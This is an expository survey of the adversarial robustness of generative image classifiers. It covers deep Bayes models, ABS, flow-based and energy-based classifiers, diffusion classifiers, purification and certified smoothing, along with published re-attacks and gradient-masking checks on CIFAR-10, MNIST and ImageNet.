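On the two-class task, all the generative models did far better than the others. Their advantage was less clear on MNIST. GBZ looked strongest under PGD but fell to 5.6% under the momentum attack, where a discriminative model did best. Such a large difference between two similar attacks suggests that at least one of them missed many adversarial examples.

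### Checks for gradient masking, and for detection

Li and colleagues checked for gradient masking by running attacks that don't use the classifier's gradients. In one, they trained an ordinary network to imitate the classifier, attacked the imitation and tested whether the altered pictures also fooled the original. In another, called SPSA, they estimated gradients from the classifier's outputs. On 1,000 MNIST digits, the four generative models kept 56% to 79% accuracy under SPSA, but 2% to 30% under PGD with exact gradients. On the two-class task, they kept 95% to 96% under SPSA and 67% to 84% under PGD.

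They concluded that gradient masking was unlikely, because the exact gradients were more useful to the attacker than the substitutes. This result rules out completely useless gradients, but it doesn't show that PGD came close to the worst possible change, since all the attacks may have been weak.

Adversarial examples transferred better within each type of model than between types. Under the momentum attack on MNIST, examples that fooled one generative model reduced the accuracy of the others to between 10% and 30%. Generative models kept 52% to 87% accuracy on examples made for discriminative models, while discriminative models mostly kept 30% to 60% on examples made for generative ones. The generative models had evidently learned different decision boundaries from the discriminative models, but those boundaries were not necessarily further from the images.

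The team also tested three rules for rejecting suspicious inputs, each set to reject 5% of ordinary training pictures. Two are the thresholds on p(x) and p(x, y) discussed earlier. The third, KL detection, needs no generative model. It compares the classifier's output probabilities with the average output for training pictures of the same class, and rejects the input if the two differ too much.

On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.3, the threshold on p(x, y) detected between 91% and 99% of the successful PGD attacks on the generative models. On the two-class photographs, with perturbations of up to 0.1, it detected only 8% to 17%, although these changes were large enough to see. Li and colleagues attribute this to their models comparing pictures pixel by pixel, which works poorly for photographs.

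They also attacked the classifier and the detector together. On MNIST, as the attack gave more weight to avoiding detection, the detection rate fell from 91% to 12%, but GBZ's accuracy rose from 36% to 91%. On the photographs, the same kind of attack left GBY with about 30% accuracy and a detection rate of about 1%.

### Classifiers on borrowed features, and the re-attack

To handle all ten classes of CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues gave the generative model the internal features of VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network, instead of pixels. This raised accuracy on unaltered pictures to around 90%. PGD with a budget of 0.02, about five brightness steps, reduced VGG16's accuracy to 0.6%. The generative GBZ kept 38% accuracy when it used features from the ninth convolutional layer, but only 6% with features from a later layer. The discriminative DBX kept 3% with the same ninth-layer features.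 The hybrid therefore seemed to combine the accuracy of the discriminative network with some of the generative model's robustness.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-attacked thirteen published defences, including GBZ, and broke all of them. They noticed that even very large perturbation budgets hadn't reduced GBZ's accuracy to zero in the original tests, which suggested that the attacks were failing for some reason other than the classifier's robustness.

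After a few standard attacks had failed, random changes to the images brought GBZ's accuracy on MNIST below 50% within a few thousand tries. The drop came from GBZ's own randomness rather than from the changes. GBZ draws new random latent vectors each time it classifies an image, and its scores varied so much that it mislabelled even an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore submit the same digit repeatedly until GBZ made a mistake.

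To find changes that worked more reliably, they took the score apart. For each class and each random latent vector, GBZ adds up four terms:

score = − picture error − label error + log prior − log posterior

The picture error measures how badly the decoder redraws the picture, and the label error measures how badly a second decoder predicts the class from the latent vector. The other two terms correct for how the encoder chose that vector. Only the label error differed much between classes, so the other terms, including the picture error, hardly affected the predicted class.

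A PGD attack on the label error alone, averaged over 100 latent vectors instead of 10 to handle the randomness, reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets of 0.3 and 8/255 respectively. Although the attack did not account for KL detection, this method caught only 20% of the altered digits and 10% of the altered photographs.

To fool the detector completely on CIFAR-10, they had to go further and alter each picture until its VGG16 features matched those of an unaltered picture from another class. The later stages then receive almost the same input as they would from a real picture of the wrong class, so the detector has no basis for detecting the change. This fooled the classifier and the detector every time. On MNIST, their attacks succeeded with 90% probability, and with 100% once they held the random numbers constant.

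The CIFAR-10 result mainly exposes the weakness of the borrowed features, since an attacker who controls them controls the generative model's entire input. The MNIST result is stronger evidence against the generative hypothesis, because that version works directly on pixels. But it also shows that GBZ was less generative in practice than its formula suggests. It chose labels almost entirely with a small network that predicts the class from the latent vector, which is close to what a discriminative classifier does. Tramèr and colleagues didn't attack ABS, and they left readers to test whether their methods work on other generative classifiers.

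### Flow-based classifiers

Flow models calculate likelihoods exactly, so they avoid the random latent vectors. Fetaya and colleagues turned the flow model Glow into a classifier by giving each class its own normal distribution over the model's output. With a classification term added to the loss, the classifier correctly labelled 99% of MNIST digits and 83% of CIFAR-10 pictures. A variant that reserves a few outputs for the label reached 84% on CIFAR-10.

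They tested it with the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, which uses gradients, and the boundary attack, which needs only the predicted labels. The boundary attack starts from a picture with the wrong label and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping the label wrong. They also adapted both attacks to avoid rejection by a threshold on p(x). For the boundary attack, they treated rejected pictures as an extra class, "non-image", and started from a real picture of the target class.

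The table shows how often an attack changed the label and escaped detection when the perturbation's L2 norm was at most 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, label only | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner, label and detector | 17% | 6% |
| Boundary attack, label only | 43% | 67% |
| Boundary attack, label and detector | 0% | 100% |

These figures count detected attacks as failures, so they don't show how easily the flow's labels could be changed. Without detection, the Carlini and Wagner attack fooled the MNIST classifier every time within an L2 norm of 1.5, which means all of the flow's protection came from rejecting inputs. ABS kept 80% accuracy within the same limit.

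On CIFAR-10, the detector gave no protection against the adapted boundary attack. This attack has to pass through blends of two real images, which the detector's threshold rejects on MNIST but accepts on CIFAR-10. A test with only the gradient attack would have shown the detector stopping at least 94% of attacks.

The likelihoods themselves are also open to attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) demonstrates attacks on Glow and another flow, RealNVP. Adversarial training made the flows more robust but lowered their likelihoods on unaltered data, and a mixed form of training made this drop smaller.

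In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020), Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues scaled a flow-based classifier up to ImageNet. Their loss has one term for modelling the images and another, weighted by β, for separating the classes. The table shows the results for different values of β. Bits per value measures how well the model predicts images, and lower is better.

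| Model | Accuracy | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| Flow without classification (β = 0) | – | 2.6 |
| β = 1 | 67.3% | 4.3 |
| β = 8 | 74.6% | 12.4 |
| β = 32 | 76.2% | 22.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – |

The classifier comes close to the accuracy of a ResNet-50 of similar design, using about twice the computation, but only by becoming a much worse model of images. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a generative classifier has learned what the images in each class look like.

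Mackowiak and colleagues found the classifier more reliable in some ways. At β = 1, when it was at least 99.7% confident, it was wrong about 3.9 times as often as its confidence implied, compared with 6.8 times for the ResNet-50. It could also detect adversarial examples and unfamiliar pictures. But the researchers report that the immunity to attacks found on simpler datasets did not hold on ImageNet.

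### Energy-based and score-based classifiers

Another approach starts from an ordinary classifier and trains it to be generative as well. The joint energy-based model (JEM) interprets the logits z₁ to z_K as unnormalised log-probabilities of the picture together with each label:

p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z

Here Z is a constant, the same for every picture, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Summing p(x, y) over the classes gives p(x), and dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives the usual softmax. JEM therefore labels pictures exactly as a discriminative network does. The generative part affects only the training, which raises p(x) for real pictures and lowers it for pictures the model generates.

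The original JEM paper reported robustness comparable to adversarial training. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers (2021)* retested JEM on CIFAR-10 with a standard attack, 20-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It compared JEM with IGEBM, an earlier energy-based model, and with JEAT, which adds adversarial training to JEM.

| Model | Unaltered pictures | PGD, 20 steps |
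|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 6.1% |
| IGEBM | 45.1% | 32.2% |
| JEAT | 85.2% | 30.6% |

Adversarial training without any generative part does better than all three. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD with the same budget and number of steps. IGEBM loses the smallest share of its accuracy, but it misclassifies more than half of the images even before the attack.

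In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested several older models for comparison with their diffusion classifier and measured a similar 8.2% for JEM at this budget. Two newer models, SBGC and HybViT, both scored 0%. SBGC, from *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021), uses a score-based model, which learns how the log-probability of a picture changes with each pixel. The classifier can compute p(x|y) from this. HybViT is a vision transformer trained both to label pictures and to remove noise from them.

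SBGC's failure matters more than that of JEM and HybViT, which choose labels much as an ordinary network does and so arguably tell us little about generative classifiers. SBGC compares the likelihoods of the picture under each class, and its accuracy still fell to zero.

Some later hybrids reversed Li and colleagues' arrangement by putting a discriminative classifier on top of generative features. One was the 2025 defence that Huang and colleagues retested, which used features from a diffusion model. Much of its apparent robustness depended on randomness, as GBZ's had.

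### What separates the models that resisted

ABS's robustness under the L2 norm is the strongest result of this period. Fetaya and colleagues call it an existence proof that conditional generative models can be very robust. In ABS, the pixels enter the score through a plain distance between the picture and an image the model generates, so a small change to the picture can't change that distance by much. In the models that failed, the pixels first pass through a deep network, such as the encoder of deep Bayes or the reversible layers of a flow. The usual training doesn't stop these networks from amplifying small changes, as ordinary classifiers do, so even an exact likelihood can be very sensitive to the pixels.

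This also explains why the protection depends on the norm. ABS limits the effect of a perturbation according to its L2 norm. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.3 stays within a max-norm budget of 0.3 but gives an L2 norm of 8.4, far beyond what the bound covers. Under that budget, ABS's accuracy fell to 8%.

Some of the resistance did not come from generative modelling. Much of the second version of ABS's resistance under the max norm came from rounding the pixels. In deep Bayes, a narrow bottleneck also made the discriminative DBX harder to fool. DBX kept 37% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at a budget of 0.2 when its latent vector had 16 numbers, compared with 3% when it had 128.

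These results also depend on the quality of the attacks. ABS was tested against a broad set of attacks, including one made for it, but its own designers ran the tests, and they acknowledged that blocking exact gradients might give it an unfair advantage. GBZ had also passed several sanity checks before outsiders found an attack that singled out its label decoder. That attack wouldn't work on ABS, which has no label decoder, but a better search for small changes to the image might.

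Photographs were the greatest obstacle. Fetaya and colleagues point out that most pixels of an MNIST digit are easy to predict once its class is known, because the average of the training digits in that class is already a good guess. A decoder for the wrong digit therefore fits badly, and the gap between d_c and d_y is large. The bound for ABS depends on this gap. Knowing that a photograph shows a cat is little help in predicting the cat's pose or the background, so the decoders for cats and dogs may fit the photograph about equally well, which leaves a small gap and a bound close to zero. When Schott and colleagues tried ABS on CIFAR-10, it labelled only 54% of the unaltered test pictures correctly.

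## Tests of classifiers built from diffusion models

Diffusion models capture photographs far better than the generative models in the earlier tests. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) turned a diffusion model into a classifier without adversarial training. They reported that it had higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the adversarially trained networks they compared it with.

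### From predicting noise to choosing a label

To train a diffusion model, a program draws random noise ε (epsilon, here not the perturbation budget) from a normal distribution, multiplies it by a strength σ and adds it to a picture x. A network receives the noisy picture x + σε and the strength σ, and learns to predict ε. A class-conditional network also receives a label, so it predicts what the noise would be if the picture showed, for example, a frog.

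Such a model can label a new picture as follows:

1. Add random noise of a known strength to the picture.
2. Have the network predict that noise once for each class.
3. For each class, compute the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise actually added.
4. Repeat this at many strengths and average the results for each class.
5. Choose the class with the smallest average error.

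Suppose pictures have a single pixel, which is always 0.2 in class A and 0.8 in class B, and the picture to classify has the value 0.3. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.4, the noisy value is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. Given label A, a perfect model predicts that the noise was (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.75, for a squared error of 0.06. Given label B, it predicts −0.75, for a squared error of 1.56, so the classifier chooses A. The random draw of ε does not affect the error in this example, because the error always equals the squared distance from the picture to the class value, divided by σ².

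The connection with Bayes' rule is an inequality from the theory of diffusion models:

log p(x|y) ≥ −(weighted average error for class y) + constant

If the two sides were equal and all classes equally common, a softmax of the negative errors would give exactly the probabilities of Bayes' rule. This also holds if the right side falls short by the same amount for every class, because that amount cancels. The approximation fails when the shortfall differs between classes, and an attacker can look for images where it does.

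The weights given to different noise strengths are another source of error. The theory prescribes these weights, but engineers usually train with others because they produce better pictures. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, a follow-up paper on provable guarantees, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) found that the prescribed weights, which are closest to Bayes' rule, classified worst of those they tried, and that the weights used in training classified best.

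### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tested the classifier on only 512 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images because attacking it takes so much computation. They used AutoAttack with a max-norm budget of 8/255, AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, and a spatial attack, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Max norm | L2 norm | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
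| Adversarial training, max norm | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial training, L2 norm | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% | 5.1% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Diffusion classifier after a preliminary step | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

The adversarially trained networks in the table learned from diffusion-generated images. The method in the last row first adjusts the input to make it more probable under the diffusion model.

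The plain diffusion classifier does far better than the earlier generative classifiers JEM, SBGC and HybViT, none of which kept more than 8.2% accuracy under the max-norm attack. But it is only about half as accurate under attack as the best adversarially trained network. With the preliminary step, it beats that network by 4.8 points, or about 24 pictures, so part of the difference could be due to chance. Since then, an adversarially trained network has reached 73.7% on the full test set.

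The diffusion classifier's more distinctive advantage is that it does fairly well under both norms without being trained for either, but the network trained for the L2 norm beats it under the L2 attack.

The spatial result is harder to interpret. The spatial attack did not change the plain classifier's accuracy at all, while the max-norm attack fooled it on nearly 300 pictures. The classifier may be immune to small spatial distortions, but one would also expect the attack to fail completely if it didn't suit the classifier.

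### The "optimal" diffusion classifier

To support the idea that a better diffusion model would make a more robust classifier, Chen and colleagues worked out what a perfect one would do. They defined the optimal model as the one with the lowest possible error on a given set of pictures. For each class, its average error is

average over noise of (1/σ²) × ‖weighted average of (x − xᵢ)‖²

where the xᵢ are the pictures of that class in the set. The pictures closest to the noisy input get the most weight. (The formula is for the version of the model that doesn't rescale pictures.) This classifier kept 100% accuracy under AutoAttack with both norms.

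However, the set includes the test pictures with their correct labels. A max-norm change of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 1.74 in L2 norm, so the correctly labelled original is always within that distance of the altered picture. If the classifier copied the label of the nearest stored picture, an attack could succeed only if a picture of another class lay within 3.5 of the original. Very few pairs of different photographs are that similar, since a distance of 3.5 corresponds to a typical difference of 16 brightness steps per value.

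The 100% result therefore shows only that the scoring rule works when the answers are already stored. A diffusion model with accurate densities for new pictures might still be easy to fool, as the exact models in the earlier counterexamples were.

On adversarial examples, the trained model's errors in predicting noise were much larger than the optimal model's. Chen and colleagues concluded that either the trained model's densities were inaccurate for these examples, or the lower bound on the likelihood was far below the true likelihood.

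### Moving the input towards higher likelihood

The preliminary step, called likelihood maximisation, is meant to move the picture out of these badly modelled regions. Because the correct class is unknown, it uses the model without a label and changes the pixels to reduce the error in predicting noise, which tends to raise p(x). If an adversarial example lies close to a real picture of the correct class, raising p(x) will probably also raise p(x|y) for that class. The procedure takes five gradient steps and can change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Allowing larger changes eventually lowered robust accuracy, perhaps because the procedure began turning pictures into members of other classes.

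The step can precede any classifier, so Chen and colleagues also tested it with a discriminative network. They tried one version that uses a single randomly chosen noise strength at each iteration and another that averages over all strengths. The next table shows accuracy under the max-norm attack. The table's 0% for an ordinary network comes from RobustBench.

| Preliminary step | Followed by a discriminative network | Followed by the diffusion classifier |
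|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.9% |
| One random strength per step | 71.7% | 80.1% |
| Average over all strengths | 2.3% | 73.2% |

The 75.67% in the earlier table comes from a faster version of the diffusion classifier, while this table uses the slower standard one. The diffusion classifier provides a large benefit in the bottom row, where it still reaches 73.2% with the averaged step while the discriminative network has almost no robustness. In the middle row, the preliminary step appears to provide almost all the robustness, since even a discriminative network reaches 71.7% with it.

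Under the L2 norm, the diffusion classifier relies less on an added step. Its accuracy is 77% on its own and 85% with the random step. The discriminative network's accuracy is 75% with the random step and 12.5% with the averaged one.

The discriminative network does much better with the random version of the step, which is odd because both versions push the picture in the same direction on average. Chen and colleagues think the extra randomness smooths out the places where adversarial examples occur. They doubt that it merely hinders the attack, because they had averaged gradients over 100 random draws. Tests of a related defence suggest that such averaging may not be enough to overcome the randomness.

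### Cleaning the picture for a discriminative network

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, uses a diffusion model only to clean the image before a discriminative network classifies it, an approach called purification. It adds a moderate amount of noise, intended to drown out the adversarial perturbation, then removes the noise with the diffusion model.

When Chen and colleagues attacked the defense again with a max-norm budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy fell from 71.29% to 44.53%. The original tests had approximated the gradient through the long denoising process, while the new attack computed it exactly, averaged it over 10 random draws and took 200 steps. Under the L2 norm, accuracy fell only from 80.60% to 75.59%.

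Chen and colleagues observed that attacks couldn't make the diffusion model turn the picture into one of another class, but that some of the perturbation survived the cleaning and fooled the discriminative network. When they replaced that network with a diffusion classifier, accuracy rose from 53.52% to 69.92%. (The paper's figures for DiffPure vary between experiments, but all are far below the original claim.)

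Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, examined where purification gets its robustness. They found that it moves an attacked picture further from the original. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance to the original rose from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of this movement came from the random noise, which affected the output about 170 times as much as small differences in the input did.

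The attacker designs a perturbation for one set of random draws but then faces another, which makes the attack harder. Liu and Wei removed this problem by using the same draws during the attack and the test. The table shows the accuracy of a purified classifier at perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | New draws, ordinary attack | New draws, averaged gradients | Same draws |
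|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Averaging gradients recovered only part of the attack's strength. The averaged perturbations had a correlation of 0.17 with the best ones for a particular set of draws, compared with 0.08 for perturbations designed for a different set. Liu and Wei treat the last column as the genuine robustness and the rest as gradient masking. They also cite three other teams' re-evaluations of diffusion purification on CIFAR-10. Two teams used random draws and found robustness of about 46%, while the third controlled the draws and found 16.8%.

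Holding the random draws fixed gives the attacker information that a real attacker may not have, so 23.7% may understate the robustness of a system that keeps its random numbers secret. However, an attacker who can submit a picture many times gets a new draw each time and needs the classifier to fail on only one of them.

The remaining robustness comes from compression. With the random draws fixed, purification shrank small differences between pictures to about a quarter of their size. A perturbation of 8 brightness steps is therefore roughly 2 steps by the time it reaches the discriminative network. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network described earlier kept 39% accuracy at 1 step and almost none at 4, so 23.7% is about what one would expect at 2. Liu and Wei found that stronger compression went with higher robust accuracy across several versions of purification.

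They didn't test diffusion classifiers, but their results cast doubt on the 71.7% accuracy that the discriminative network kept after the random likelihood step. The diffusion classifier depends less on that randomness. Replacing the random step with the averaged one lowered its accuracy by only about 7 points, from 80.1% to 73.2%, and the lower figure is more trustworthy.

### How thoroughly the diffusion classifier was attacked

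AutoAttack can use ordinary gradients against the plain diffusion classifier. Adding the preliminary step makes an exact attack harder, because that step itself follows a gradient and the attack then needs the gradient of a gradient. Computing this takes so much memory that Chen and colleagues could do it only for a version with a single likelihood step.

For the five-step version, they approximated the gradient with BPDA. On the one-step version, accuracy was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with BPDA, which is good evidence that BPDA works for one step. The other four steps raised accuracy by nearly 6 points, but they did not check that gain with exact gradients. BPDA may be less accurate when the picture is changed five times instead of once.

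They also tried an attack that keeps p(x) high while changing the label, so that likelihood maximisation would be less likely to undo the change. Accuracy under this attack was 77.54%, slightly higher than under the standard attack. In another attack, they tried to make the classifier's scores match those of an unaltered picture from another class, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had recommended for other defences. Accuracy was then 90.04%, marginally above that on unaltered pictures, so the attack failed completely and adds little evidence of robustness.

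Checks for gradient masking were more reassuring. When Chen and colleagues recomputed the gradient with new random noise, it pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98. The gradients were about as large as those of adversarially trained networks. Averaging the gradient over 5 or 10 draws of noise instead of one made no difference on 64 test pictures.

As a control, Chen and colleagues trained a diffusion network with the usual cross-entropy loss, so that it learned to separate the classes without having to predict noise well. It labelled 82% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0%. The attacks can therefore break a classifier with this structure and this source of randomness. The result also suggests that the diffusion classifier's robustness comes from learning to remove noise, since this network had lost that ability and generated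 pictures that looked like noise.

All these attacks came from the classifier's designers, and GBZ had also passed its designers' checks before outsiders broke it.

### Guarantees

Chen and colleagues proved that the plain diffusion classifier resists any attack that changes the picture by up to a given size. The classifier's network only receives pictures with noise added. If an attacker changes the picture by much less than the strength of the noise, the noisy pictures before and after the change are mostly the same, so the average output can't change much, even if the network is very sensitive.

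The proof shows that a change δ can alter the probability of any class by at most K × ‖δ‖₂, where

K = 0.35 × (0.80 + 2/√D) × average of (w/σ)

D is the number of pixel values, and w is the weight given to each noise strength σ. If the two most probable classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no change shorter than (p₁ − p₂) / (2K) can flip the label.

The diffusion classifier resists attacks better than SBGC, which is built from the same family of models. This is probably partly because the diffusion classifier averages errors over noisy copies of the image, which limits its sensitivity, while SBGC computes likelihoods by integration. If so, some of the diffusion classifier's robustness comes from the noise rather than from Bayes' rule.

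However, the guarantee is very weak. Even a fully confident classifier would be protected only against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.39, and the average guarantee on real pictures was 0.0002. Changing one pixel value by one brightness step gives a perturbation with a norm about twenty times larger than that average. Ignoring the weak noise strengths, where w/σ is largest, raised the average to 0.156. Chen and colleagues point out that this does not necessarily make the classifier more robust in practice, because pictures with only strong noise are harder to label.

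Chen and colleagues got much better guarantees by combining the classifier with randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of a picture. This requires a classifier that can label noisy pictures. Earlier methods, such as *DiffSmooth* (2023), cleaned each copy with a diffusion model and then labelled it with a discriminative network. Chen and colleagues instead derived approximate likelihoods for the noisy copies themselves, so the diffusion model could also choose the label.

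The table shows certified accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures. DensePure, an earlier method, cleans the copies for a discriminative network trained with extra data.

| L2 norm of the change | Diffusion classifier with smoothing | DensePure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 64.6% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 50.4% |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 37.4% |

The diffusion classifier did better even though it used a tenth as many noisy copies, and having fewer copies makes certification harder. No later attack can reduce these figures, apart from the small chance of error that comes with sampling.

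They don't confirm the 75.67% under the max norm, though, because the smoothed classifier is a different classifier with no likelihood step. A max-norm change of 8/255 can also be much larger in L2 norm than the distances in the table.

### Other datasets

Tests on datasets other than CIFAR-10 used even fewer pictures. Chen and colleagues tested 128 pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 256 from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 and 4/255, respectively.

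| Classifier | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked | Restricted ImageNet, unaltered | Restricted ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network compared | 75.2% | 42.7% | 86.7% | 56.6% |
| DiffPure | 39.1% | 7.8% | 81.3% | 29.3% |
| Diffusion classifier after likelihood step | 80.5% | 53.1% | 87.5% | 58.4% |

The lead on CIFAR-100 is 10 points, or about 13 pictures. The plain diffusion classifier kept 39.1% accuracy there, close to that of the adversarially trained network. On Restricted ImageNet, the lead is only four or five pictures, which is practically a tie.

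Chen and colleagues certified their smoothed classifier on full ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy was 46.3% at an L2 distance of 0.25, compared with 37.5% for the best earlier method listed, and 32.8% at a distance of 1.0, compared with 18.6%. The version used for the shorter distance labelled 54.4% of unaltered images correctly, far below the accuracy of an ordinary network on full-sized photographs.

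Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model's likelihoods could identify corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. The likelihoods separated blurred and noisy pictures from normal ones, but worked poorly on pictures altered to look foggy or frosty. Rejecting strange inputs by their likelihood therefore remains difficult even with a better image model.

### The cost of labelling a picture

The diffusion classifier has to run its network once for every class at every noise strength. On one consumer graphics card, the standard version with the likelihood step took 9.86 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. DiffPure took about 0.6 seconds, and an adversarially trained network took 0.01.

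Chen and colleagues reduced this to 1.43 seconds by changing the network's last layer to predict the noise for all ten classes at once. With normal training, this version classified only 60% of pictures correctly, although it generated pictures just as well as the original and had almost the same loss. Its noise predictions for different classes had become nearly identical. They solved the problem by training it to copy the original model's prediction for each class.

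Using fewer noise strengths also saves time, but in the first paper it clearly reduced robust accuracy, though it hardly affected accuracy on unaltered pictures. In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues added the same noise to the picture for every class. Some random draws are harder to predict than others, so sharing them keeps a class from losing because it got harder draws. Eight strengths were then enough to maintain accuracy. For ImageNet, they quickly ruled out classes with large errors and spent the remaining computation on the rest. Together, these changes reduced the computation by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet.

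Certification still takes an extremely large amount of computation, because the classifier has to label thousands of noisy copies of each picture. The best CIFAR-10 results took about a billion network runs per picture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this much computation makes the benefits mainly theoretical.

### Classifiers on frozen diffusion features

It takes less compute to run the diffusion model once and train a small classifier on its internal features, leaving the diffusion model unchanged. The result is a discriminative classifier, but it could gain some robustness from features that the diffusion model learned by removing noise. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) tried this with diffusion models trained without labels.

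Their CIFAR-10 results depend heavily on how much noise they added before computing the features. With little noise, a classifier using an attention layer labelled 88% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 2% under a 20-step PGD attack. With more noise, the figures were 73% and 39%. On ImageNet, a linear classifier labelled 61.9% of unaltered pictures correctly and 46.3% under a 10-step attack.

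These results suggest that some of the attacks were unreliable. The attention classifier with more noise kept 39% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 56% under AutoAttack, which should be much stronger. It kept 44% under an improved version of PGD that is one of the attacks in AutoAttack, yet under the same conditions accuracy can't be higher against all of AutoAttack than against one of its attacks. Random noise in the classifier is a likely cause. One of the linear classifiers had the opposite pattern, with 61% under PGD and 4% under AutoAttack.

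When Huang and colleagues retested this method with the averaged gradients described earlier, its robust accuracy dropped substantially. They also tried adversarial training on the diffusion model's encoder, which reached 55.8% robust accuracy, barely above the 55.3% of a convolutional network trained without a diffusion model. The encoder's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 3 points higher than the network's. The diffusion features therefore gave adversarial training a slightly better starting point but could not replace it.

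### Natural shifts and shortcuts

Diffusion classifiers also do well when test pictures differ from training pictures in ways that no attacker chose. This robustness to natural shifts is separate from robustness to attacks. A natural shift might be a new hospital's way of staining tissue samples.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li and colleagues tested generative classifiers on five standard datasets for such shifts, including the bird photographs mentioned earlier. The table shows accuracy on the other four. It is measured on the worst-affected group, except for the tissue samples, where it is measured on samples from a hospital not seen in training.

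| Task | Ordinary training | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs of celebrities | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue samples | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite pictures | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Online comments (text) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The text classifier is a language model rather than a diffusion model, so the advantage isn't specific to models that remove noise. But using it lowered accuracy on ordinary comments from 90.6% to 79.8%. On the tissue samples and satellite pictures, the generative classifier was more accurate on ordinary data too.

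Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, which found that diffusion classifiers tend to make the same mistakes as people. Li and colleagues note that large pretrained diffusion models rely more on shape than other classifiers and handle corrupted images better, but caution that these differences may come from the extra training data or from training to remove noise, rather than from classifying generatively.

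None of these results measures resistance to adversarial perturbations. Li and colleagues cite evidence that resistance to attack doesn't carry over to natural shifts. Resistance to natural shifts may not carry over to attacks either, because a classifier that doesn't rely on the background behind a bird can still change its answer when an attacker alters every pixel by a few brightness steps.
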